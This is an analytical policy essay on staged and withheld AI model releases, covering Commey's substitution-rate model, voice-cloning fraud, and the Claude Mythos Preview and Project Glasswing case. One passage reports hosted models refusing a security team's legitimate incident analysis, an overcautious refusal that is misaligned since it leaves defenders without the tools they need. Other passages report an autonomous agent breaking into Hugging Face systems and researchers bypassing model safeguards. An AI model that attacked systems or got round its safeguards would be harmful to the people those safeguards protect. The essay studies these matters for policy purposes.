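The adversaries' advantage nearly disappears when open models catch up quickly, because a public release reaches both groups on the same day. Suppose both groups can expect a comparable open model after four months on average, a typical recent lag for language models, in addition to their other routes. That adds 3 to each group's yearly rate and cuts the adversaries' lead from 0.18 discounted years, or about 67 days, to about five days. Unequal delay is therefore a stronger objection to withholding a model that will stay scarce for years than to withholding one that others will match within months.

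### Why faster adversaries don't settle the matter

Opportunistic misusers have almost no substitutes in Commey's calculation. If the rate at which they find substitutes is close to zero, they lose nearly the full 2.86 discounted years when a model is withheld, about three times what defenders lose. Delaying these misusers can therefore justify withholding a model even if it does little to delay a state agency.

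Commey also calculates how much immediate release would add to each group's expected capability at a chosen date. If the model adds a capability *q* to a group with rate λ, the gain from release after *t* years is:

Gain = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

The second factor is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. This table shows the gains after one year. The last two rows come from Commey's paper and are counterexamples to the idea that release mainly helps defenders.

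| Case | Adversaries' gain | Defenders' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates, model equally useful to both | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster (λ_S = 0.2, λ_D = 1.5) | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Adversaries are faster (λ_S = 2, λ_D = 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to them | 0.68 | 0.61 |

If *q* were 1, opportunistic misusers would gain close to 1 in each case. But a gain in capability is not the same as harm or protection. A thousand people playing with a new tool may do less damage than one competent gang, and a model that finds software flaws protects people only once someone has written, tested and installed the fixes.

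If a state adversary already has an adequate substitute, withholding can be justified only by the other harm it prevents, such as opportunistic misuse.

### Four policies compared

Commey combined these effects into a welfare score and used it to compare four release policies. The score counts the benefits of access and subtracts misuse, the harm from adversaries gaining on defenders, and a one-time penalty because nobody can recall published weights. A higher score is better, and zero has no special meaning.

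| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations in which it scores best |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once, with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders the model first, then publish the weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Keep the model under controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Publish the weights at once, with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares come from 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the two rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of access. Commey chose the range for each input, so the shares aren't probabilities. The share for controlled access fell to 7.7% with narrower ranges and rose to 32.3% with wider ones, nearly level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Anyone citing the 43.6% as evidence for open release would also have to defend Commey's original ranges.

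How the results change is more informative than the shares themselves. The share of combinations in which controlled access came out best rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. How quickly adversaries found substitutes mattered less, with the share falling from 25.3% when they were slowest to 12.9% when they were fastest. The assumed benefits of release mattered at least as much as adversaries' speed.

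Safeguards on open weights help in many of these combinations, even though sophisticated users can remove them. The baseline assumption is that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. When there is little misuse to deter, the loss to defenders can outweigh the benefit of deterrence, so nearly unrestricted release is sometimes the best option.

### Would attackers get the model anyway?

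Commey's rates measure one part of a release's marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* sets out six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Find evidence of how much risk open models add.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
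6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Of seven studies of misuse assessed this way, only one, on child sexual abuse material, covered every step fully. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), the study of voice cloning, identified the threat clearly but barely compared open models with closed ones or with other technology. A study with such gaps can't show how much harm open release adds, though its conclusions may still be right.

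The answer also depends on the kind of misuse. In 2024 the marginal risk of open models appeared low for finding software flaws, since attackers already had automated tools for that. It was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had made much easier to produce. Even a complete assessment of marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, since it leaves out the benefits of release and any risks nobody has thought of.

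In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use "counterfactual possession" to mean the chance that attackers would get withheld knowledge anyway. Attackers might discover it themselves, learn it from other attackers, or wait for another researcher to publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher should ignore the last possibility and ask what the whole field should do. Otherwise every developer can justify releasing its model by saying that another developer will release one anyway.

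Replication lag depends partly on whether other companies choose to publish, which is a serious objection to relying on it. But a developer controls only its own model, so relying on the lag makes most sense before anyone has published a comparable model, when developers might still hold back, as they did for a time with GPT-2.

Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against thinking only about the most capable attackers. Publication helps people most when they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight can help an expert team that was close to finding it, while code helps people who couldn't have written it from a paper. Finished weights help those who couldn't afford to train a model, and an easy-to-use app helps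 people with hardly any technical skill.

### Using the delay to adapt

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that withholding should be used to gain time to prepare, and that trying to block access indefinitely would fail. Matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper, so a government trying to keep that ability from everyone would have to monitor more and more people using less and less computing power. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* draws a comparison with controlling nuclear weapons, which took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was feasible only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

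"Adaptation buffer" is Toner's term for the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a model and that ability becoming widely available. In that time, governments and companies could train the operators of power grids and water systems, build defensive software with the best models, and plan how to recover from a major attack. Much of this work doesn't require access to the withheld model. Toner supports modest delays in open release because they lengthen the buffer, and better forecasting because it lets people start preparing sooner. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to restricting what models can do.

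Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. How much time people need depends heavily on what they have to change. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped build the open copy of GPT-2, criticized OpenAI's delay of several months by comparing it with computer security, where researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that software is unusually easy to fix. A company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet.

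The habit of trusting a familiar voice can't be patched like a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone in 2019. People recognize one another by voice because it is useful and usually works. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but a phone company would have to analyze private calls and would sometimes flag real people.

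The people who need to adapt may also never use a speech model. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) studied 35 incidents involving synthetic speech from 2019 to 2023. In some such attacks, callers used synthetic voices to report invented threats so that the police would close a school or raid an innocent person's home. A bank's new checks would not protect the people whose homes are raided.

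### What withholding costs researchers and small defenders

The clearest objection to withholding a model is that it shuts out people who would use it well. Researchers need the weights to study what happens inside a model. Hosted access also limits simpler experiments, according to Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*. An API may hide the probabilities a model gives to possible next words. Its owner can also change or withdraw the model without warning, making experiments impossible to repeat. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* adds that safety filters can block legitimate studies, such as simulations of abusive behavior on social media.

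Developers might reply that they can give researchers access without releasing the model to everyone. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, although it chose the researchers itself. Even open weights aren't always enough for research. To learn where a model's biases came from, for instance, researchers also need its training data.

Small defenders may be unable to join a program that gives access to a withheld model, or to use a hosted model when they need it most. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some of the systems of the model platform Hugging Face. Commey reports that the company's security team tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the evidence from outside companies.

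This is only one incident, and nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse such work. But it shows that a defender can have an account with a leading AI company and still lack a usable tool. As alternatives to public release, Commey suggests that companies could offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have checked, or that operators of critical systems could keep an approved model on their own servers.

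Cost is a less convincing objection. Open weights are usually free, but running them takes staff and computing power. Eiras and colleagues note that whether this is cheaper than a hosted service depends on the organization. Large companies can generally afford it more easily than the small ones that open release is supposed to help.

### Does withholding mainly serve the developer?

Withholding a model can also be profitable, because controlled access protects subscription income, keeps customers dependent on the developer and gives it data about how they use the model. Commey points out that the developer gets these benefits even if withholding makes nobody safer. A company that profits from restricting access but isn't harmed when defenders are excluded may therefore withhold too much. Eiras and colleagues note that some leading AI companies have called for tighter regulation, and they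 think such regulation would put open developers at risk.

Open release can serve commercial interests too. A company can use free weights to undercut a competitor, attract outside developers or make its own technology the standard, while much of the harm from misuse falls on others. Meta has acknowledged that it benefits from wide adoption of its Llama models. A profit motive is therefore a reason to check a developer's argument for either policy, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

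To make that check possible, Commey proposes that developers say which groups a policy affects, what substitutes each group has, and what protections defenders can put in place and by when. They should also name the events that would reopen the decision, such as a new open model or a sharp fall in the cost of running one. A developer that can't name anyone it is delaying has a weak safety case for withholding a model, though it may still have good commercial reasons.

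### Which tools do voice fraudsters use?

Organized fraud rings are the main sophisticated adversaries in voice cloning. Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that they use cloned voices, but it seldom shows which software they use.

A US indictment unsealed on November 5, 2026 alleges that three men and their accomplices stole about $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*, they first posed as a company's chief executive and messaged accounting staff about a confidential deal. They then used AI to imitate the executive's voice, and sometimes face, in a call. The fake executive referred the employee to a fake lawyer, who usually used a real lawyer's name and arranged the payment. The indictment doesn't identify the AI tools. The three men were awaiting extradition, according to The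 Pulse of NH's *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs*, and prosecutors have yet to prove the allegations.

Broader surveys don't identify the tools either. For *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) collected 569 incidents from databases and government agencies and 1,067 reports from people in the United States. They name ElevenLabs and Resemble AI as widely used commercial services, and Coqui and Tortoise as open software that people often run themselves, but they are describing users in general, most of whom are presumably not criminals. In 2023 the security company Recorded Future found that criminals were already abusing voice cloning and called ElevenLabs one of the most popular platforms on the market, but this doesn't establish how much of the fraud involved ElevenLabs then or involves it now.

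There is no good public estimate of how often fraud rings use hosted services rather than downloaded models. This matters for policy because the companies that run hosted services could close the rings' accounts and help the police trace them, but nobody can do either when a ring uses a downloaded model.

Withholding voice cloners did not prevent the alleged $129 million fraud that began in July 2024. At the time, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were withholding theirs, and OpenAI was limiting its own to a few partners. Unless the group had stolen one of those models, it used something else. A better clone might not have helped much, because the alleged scheme also relied on forged messages, secrecy agreements, real lawyers' names and a handwritten script for discouraging employees from talking to colleagues.

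### Casual impersonators

Casual impersonators have far more substitutes for a withheld model than Commey assumes opportunistic misusers have. In March 2025 Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* assessed Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify, and found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* identified the four as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, and reported that the safeguards of five of the six companies were easy to bypass. Some of these services may have improved since.

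Substitutes have a large effect on Commey's calculation. If a casual impersonator who can't use a withheld model needs a month on average to find another service that is good enough, the rate of finding one is 12 per year. That person then loses 1/(12 + 0.35) years, or about 30 days, because the model is withheld. With no substitutes, the loss would be 2.86 discounted years.

Someone who wants to deceive people with a cloned voice may not need the best clone available. Sharma and colleagues mention a high school athletic director who used AI to fake racist remarks by the school's principal. A short recording like that doesn't involve a live conversation. The "granny scam", in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, is more demanding, and it is older than voice cloning. Rahul Sood of Pindrop, which sells fraud detection, told Axios that such scams now happen faster and the voices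 are more believable (*AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025).

Withholding could still delay casual misuse in two situations. A new model might do something existing services can't, such as making a convincing clone from a noisy voicemail. Or its developer might be about to put cloning into a very popular app, as OpenAI could have done with Voice Engine. Consent checks at existing services would also make withholding more effective, because they would remove the easiest substitutes.

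### Banks and detector builders

Withholding a voice-cloning model could delay people building detectors for voice fraud, even when plenty of other cloners are available. They may need audio from that particular model because another model can leave different traces, whereas an attacker can use any cloner that sounds right.

The developer can solve much of this problem by sharing audio instead of weights, as OpenAI did with text generated by GPT-2. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), for example, restricts its cloned recordings to approved, non-commercial research. Applicants must give their identity, institution and purpose, and agree not to pass on the recordings or use them to impersonate anyone. These terms can't prevent every leak, but leaked recordings are much less useful to a fraudster than a leaked model. Companies can also work directly with detector makers, as ElevenLabs began doing with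 Reality Defender in 2025.

Publishing a detector can also help attackers, who can test their fakes against it and keep only those that pass. Shevlane and Dafoe report that when the developers of the text generator Grover filtered its output this way, the remaining articles were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them. A developer may therefore do better to share a detector with banks and phone companies than to publish it.

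Banks can do a lot to prevent voice-cloning fraud without a detector or a cloner. In October 2024 the alleged fraud ring persuaded an employee of a large New York investment bank to authorize a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it before the money left. Prosecutors listed six successful thefts from other targets, worth about $32 million in total. Criminals had faked a chief executive's voice in much the same way in 2019, so companies had about five years' warning before this scheme allegedly began.

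## What has the withholding of Claude Mythos shown?

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to selected organizations so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public but blocked its most dangerous hacking abilities. As of early December, no open-weight model seems to have matched Mythos Preview at hacking. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, but by November maintainers of other open-source software had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

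### Who got the model first

*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the public learned of the model in March through a data leak. Anthropic announced it on April 7, alongside a defender-first program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

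Anthropic said the purpose was to secure the world's most critical software before such abilities spread to people who would misuse them. It set no end date, but expected the work to continue for "many months" and promised a public report within 90 days. It didn't plan to release Mythos Preview, but hoped to release other models of that class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

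| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations have Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | Anthropic admits about 150 more |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| June 12 | US export controls lead Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide, and Mythos 5 returns for some US organizations |
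| September 1 | Fable 5.1 goes to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners |
| October 6 | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |

(The June expansion comes from Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the September release from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).)

### What the public got in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen each exchange for requests to block. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Even so, in Anthropic's early data, at least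 95% of sessions never needed the weaker model.

Anthropic therefore staged the release by function, as OpenAI did with Voice Engine. The public got most of the model's general ability after 63 days, while only vetted users got its full hacking ability.

On May 22 Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a public release. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Nolan that the company had become more confident in its safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. It also had commercial reasons to sell its best model, having filed confidentially for a stock market listing about a week before the launch.

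Fable 5 was public for three days before Anthropic suspended it. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of its safeguards, and the US government responded by barring foreigners from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone, including the defenders who were using Mythos 5.

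Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the bypass more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

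### How soon did closed rivals catch up?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April, and at first it looked about as good as Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows that its short hacking tasks barely distinguished the two models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process.

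Mythos Preview did better on AISI's two simulated networks.

| Simulated network | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With only ten attempts per model, either difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives stronger evidence by combining about fifteen hacking tests. It estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that performed about as well as GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing's partners received was much better, especially at turning a known flaw into a working attack.

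A rival therefore came close to matching Mythos Preview within weeks of the announcement. By October the best closed models were six points ahead of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. It's unclear when another company's model first passed Mythos Preview.

A rival closed model also doesn't end the scarcity for attackers if its developer restricts the same abilities. According to Axios, OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its most capable hacking models only to vetted researchers and partners. To get those abilities, anyone else would have to get around the safeguards, steal the weights or wait for an open model.

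### Has an open model matched it?

Open models were still far behind in July. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed notes that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures capability and may overstate what the public could get those models to do.

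*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security company Irregular, reached a similar conclusion. Kimi K3 solved challenges on which GLM-5.2 had failed completely, but none in Irregular's hardest set.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the government tests. Park (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* that Moonshot was due to publish the weights four days after the test results came out. With the weights, an attacker could use all of Kimi K3's hacking ability, whereas Anthropic blocked most of Fable 5's.

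GLM-5.3 later came within five points of Mythos Preview on the cybersecurity index, and on October 16 Epoch AI still ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model at hacking. So no open model had matched Mythos Preview on that measure for at least 192 days after its announcement. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger general model, on November 4. It could have narrowed or even closed the gap, but nobody seems to have published a comparable hacking score for it.

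The remaining gap may close soon. The best closed score on the index rose from 157 in March to 171 in October, about two points a month. At that rate, an open model would gain the missing five points in two and a half months, around the end of the year. This is a rough estimate, because open models improve in jumps.

### How good were the forecasts?

In the best-known forecast, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said in an interview at the Semafor World Economy conference on April 13 that Mythos was not "a special model" and that other companies would have similar ones in a few months. He expected Chinese open-weight models with the same abilities "a year to a year and a half later", according to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026).

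It's unclear whether Clark was counting from the interview or from the rivals' models. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) summarizes the forecast as "within a year and a half", which suggests he was counting from the interview. That would put the open models between April and October 2027, while counting from the rivals' models would put them somewhat later.

In the week of the announcement, Nathan Lambert gave a wider range in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, putting the usual delay at 6 to 18 months from when a closed lab has an ability. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally by late February, so this range began by late August 2026 and ends by late August 2027.

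| Forecast | What it predicted | Result by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, April | Similar models from other companies in a few months | Roughly right, since GPT-5.5 came close within weeks |
| Clark, April | Chinese open-weight models a year to a year and a half later | Not due before April 2027, but possibly too slow |
| Lambert, April | An open model after 6 to 18 months | No known match yet, with up to nine months left |
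| Anthropic, May | Many companies would "soon" have such models | Too vague to score |

The July tests show that open models had not yet closed the gap, at least for attacks that a model carries out by itself. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had claimed in June that they had. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thought open models could look strong on the surface but sometimes lacked the ability to generalize. Clark works for a company that sells closed models, but the results on long attacks support this view.

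### What defenders found

Glasswing's partners found flaws much faster than they had before. In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

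Public records show the same surge. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organizations disclosed each month. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May.

This doesn't show how many of those flaws only Mythos Preview could have found. Project Glasswing came with a lot of free computing, and an older model with as much might have found many of them. The startup AISLE says that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's first scan of curl, a data transfer tool whose developers had already checked it with other AI tools, found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

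The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the program a "fantastic PR move" and saying it was simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's more cautious conclusion fits the evidence better. Mythos Preview was clearly better at developing attacks and raised fewer false alarms, but its advantage in finding flaws remains uncertain.

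If older models can find most of the same flaws, withholding Mythos Preview hurts defenders less than attackers. Attackers also need to turn a flaw into a working attack, which is where the model was furthest ahead.

### How many flaws did they fix?

No total exists for the partners' fixes, since most partners work on private code. The best figures are for open-source software, which Anthropic has been scanning itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes running counts, which include flaws that other Claude models found.

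| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Fixes installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

The security company VulnCheck gives a much lower number of fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, just 15 more than in early September. But VulnCheck also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, which suggests that the ledger is incomplete. (A flaw can be published before anyone fixes it, so 442 isn't a count of fixes either.)

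More than 1,600 entries in the ledger were for flaws that someone else had already reported. VulnCheck treats these duplicates as a failure of the program, but they also suggest that other people, perhaps with other tools, were finding many of the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending.

VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442 published flaws, and it takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number alone isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic exaggerated or defenders fixed the right flaws in time, as they had hoped to.

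### Why fixing took so long

Anthropic could find flaws much faster than people could check them. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, or about 17%, and confirmed that 94% of the ones they reviewed were real. The model was less reliable at judging how serious a flaw was. In May, reviewers agreed with its rating for only 62% of the flaws it had marked as serious.

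Maintainers, often volunteers, then had to write the fixes. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Anthropic has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them. In October it launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Leaving the checks to maintainers may get reports out sooner, but it gives them more work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. Of those, nineteen weren't security flaws and six were minor.

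Companies that fix their own code can move much faster than open-source maintainers. Anthropic said in May that its business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model available to the public, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers had fixed less than a third as many by November. The flaws may have differed greatly in severity, but the comparison suggests that the main shortage for open-source software was people, not access to the best model.

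A fix protects users only once they install it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a flaw as fixed when a patch appears after the report, but nobody seems to have measured how many users installed those patches. Delays in installing them can be dangerous, because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, as Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox showed.

Operators of power grids, hospitals and similar systems may take especially long to install fixes. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings* that many of them find it very hard to do so. Ji also doubted how much the program would help organizations with few resources, and questioned whether AI companies should decide who gets to take part.

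### Did the delay help?

Lambert argues that the alarm over open models was misplaced, and that similar fears about GPT-2 and GPT-4 came and went. Commentators were now treating one model's hacking ability as a reason to oppose open models in general. Lambert also argues that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over the technology while others kept developing it.

Lambert also doubts that publishing such a model would make everyone dangerous. Lambert's rough guess is that running a model of that size would take about 100 data-center chips and cost around $10,000 a day, so most people couldn't use it, though the best attackers would get better tools. Defenders could adapt a strong open model to protect their own systems, and wouldn't have to rely on one company to judge how dangerous the technology was.

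The cost argument is weaker than it looks, because many customers can share one hosted copy of an open model. AISI based its estimate of $46 for a long attack with GLM-5.2 on prices for this kind of hosting. A host can refuse suspicious customers, but anyone can set up a rival service with the same weights.

Lambert concedes that Mythos is a harder case than GPT-2 or GPT-4, because attacks on software are a present rather than hypothetical danger. Releasing open models might become morally questionable once they pass a certain level of hacking ability. Lambert is also unsure how much defenders could fix during months of private access.

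The figures since then partly answer the question. Defenders fixed many flaws where one organization owned the code and employed the programmers, as at Mozilla. They fixed far fewer where Anthropic's reports had to pass through outside reviewers and then volunteers. Even 629 fixes can matter a great deal if they are in important programs. One was in wolfSSL, security software that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake version of a bank's website.

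The case for withholding Mythos Preview therefore doesn't depend on defenders fixing everything. For at least six months, no known open model could match its hacking ability, and each serious flaw defenders fixed in that time was one fewer for attackers to use later. But nobody has estimated how many attacks this prevented, or how many of the same flaws defenders would have fixed with the models they already had.

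## How long should each stage of a release last?

A stage meant to give defenders a head start should last about as long as they need to put protection in place, provided they are likely to finish before attackers find a substitute. If substitutes arrive after four months on average, extending a stage from six months to twelve raises the defenders' chance of finishing first only from 43% to 45%, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 61%. If substitutes take two years, the longer stage is well worth it. For voice cloning, the best length depends on whether an attack needs only clear speech or a close copy of someone's voice. Longer stages also help less when defenders are slow to act, as many have been since OpenAI asked them to prepare in 2024.

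### The race against a substitute

Suppose a developer gives a model to selected defenders today and plans to publish it after τ years. In Commey's calculation, the stage succeeds if the defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers get an adequate substitute and before the public release.

Let μ be the yearly rate at which defenders finish and λ the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute. If both rates stay constant, defenders take 1/μ years on average and attackers take 1/λ. The chance *P* that the defenders finish in time follows in three steps:

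1. The probability density of the defenders finishing at time *t* is μe^(−μ*t*).
2. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λ*t*).
3. Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every moment before the release gives *P*.

*P* = ∫ μe^(−(μ+λ)*t*) d*t* from 0 to τ = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the defenders' chance of winning if the developer never publishes the model. The expression in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the release date. A longer stage raises only the expression in brackets, which can't exceed 1, so *P* never rises above μ/(μ + λ).

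Commey's baseline value for μ is 2.5, which means defenders take 4.8 months on average. The table combines this value with two values of λ. An average lag of four months, similar to that of recent open language models, gives λ = 3. An average lag of 24 months, about as long as open speech models took to imitate voices as closely as Seed-TTS, gives λ = 0.5.

| Length of stage | Success with a 4-month average lag | Success with a 24-month average lag |
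|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 17% | 18% |
| 3 months | 34% | 44% |
| 6 months | 43% | 65% |
| 12 months | 45% | 79% |
| 24 months | 45% | 83% |

With the four-month lag, the defenders or the attackers have finished by month six in 94% of cases, so extra time seldom changes the result. With the 24-month lag, neither has finished by then in 22% of cases, and another six months adds 14 percentage points.

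Speeding up defenders helps more when the lag is short. With the four-month lag, a six-month stage succeeds 61% of the time if defenders take 2.4 months on average instead of 4.8. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do more good by paying for programmers and testing than by giving up another six months of sales.

If many organizations have to protect themselves and all work at the same rate, *P* is also the average share that finish in time. The chance that all of them finish in time is much lower, which matters when an attacker needs to find only one unprotected organization. For ten organizations working independently, that chance is 6% with the four-month lag and 57% with the 24-month lag, even if the developer never publishes the model.

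These results depend on substitutes arriving at random. If they arrive at a constant rate and take four months on average, half arrive within 2.8 months. If a substitute always took exactly four months, defenders would have that whole period to themselves, and any stage of at least four months would succeed 57% of the time (1 − e^(−2.5/3)). Extending the stage beyond four months would not lengthen their head start.

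A long stage can still be unlikely to succeed. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take an average of two years and attackers take three months. A one-year stage then succeeds 11% of the time, and a stage with no end would do no better.

Commey also calculated a best stage length of 1.72 years for the baseline case, where λ is 0.95, but warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum. The head start can't explain most of that length, since *P* is 70% after one year and only 72% after 1.72 years. The longer stage scores better mainly because it also postpones casual misuse and the irreversible step of publishing the weights, while the assumed penalty for delay is small.

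### Estimating λ from a benchmark lag

A measured replication lag is only a rough guide to λ. Commey distinguishes the time until someone releases a comparable model from the time a particular attacker needs to get a usable substitute. Commey finds that current evidence doesn't establish the attacker's rate.

Estimates of λ based on benchmark lags can be too low because they don't account for theft, leaks and secret development. Suppose attackers would steal the model after two years on average, which adds 0.5 to λ. If the open lag averages 24 months, the added risk lowers the success rate of a twelve-month stage from 79% to 69%. If the lag averages four months, the rate falls only from 45% to 42%, since an open model would usually arrive before the theft.

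A benchmark lag can also make λ look too high. An open model with the same score may need hardware that the attacker can't get, or it may fail at the attacker's particular task.

The constant rate is another simplification, because it implies that after six months without a substitute, attackers still face the same average wait as on the first day. Open developers have usually made progress by then. By October 2026, GLM-5.3 was within five points of Claude Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, which was good reason to raise any estimate of λ made in April.

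### Deadlines for software flaws

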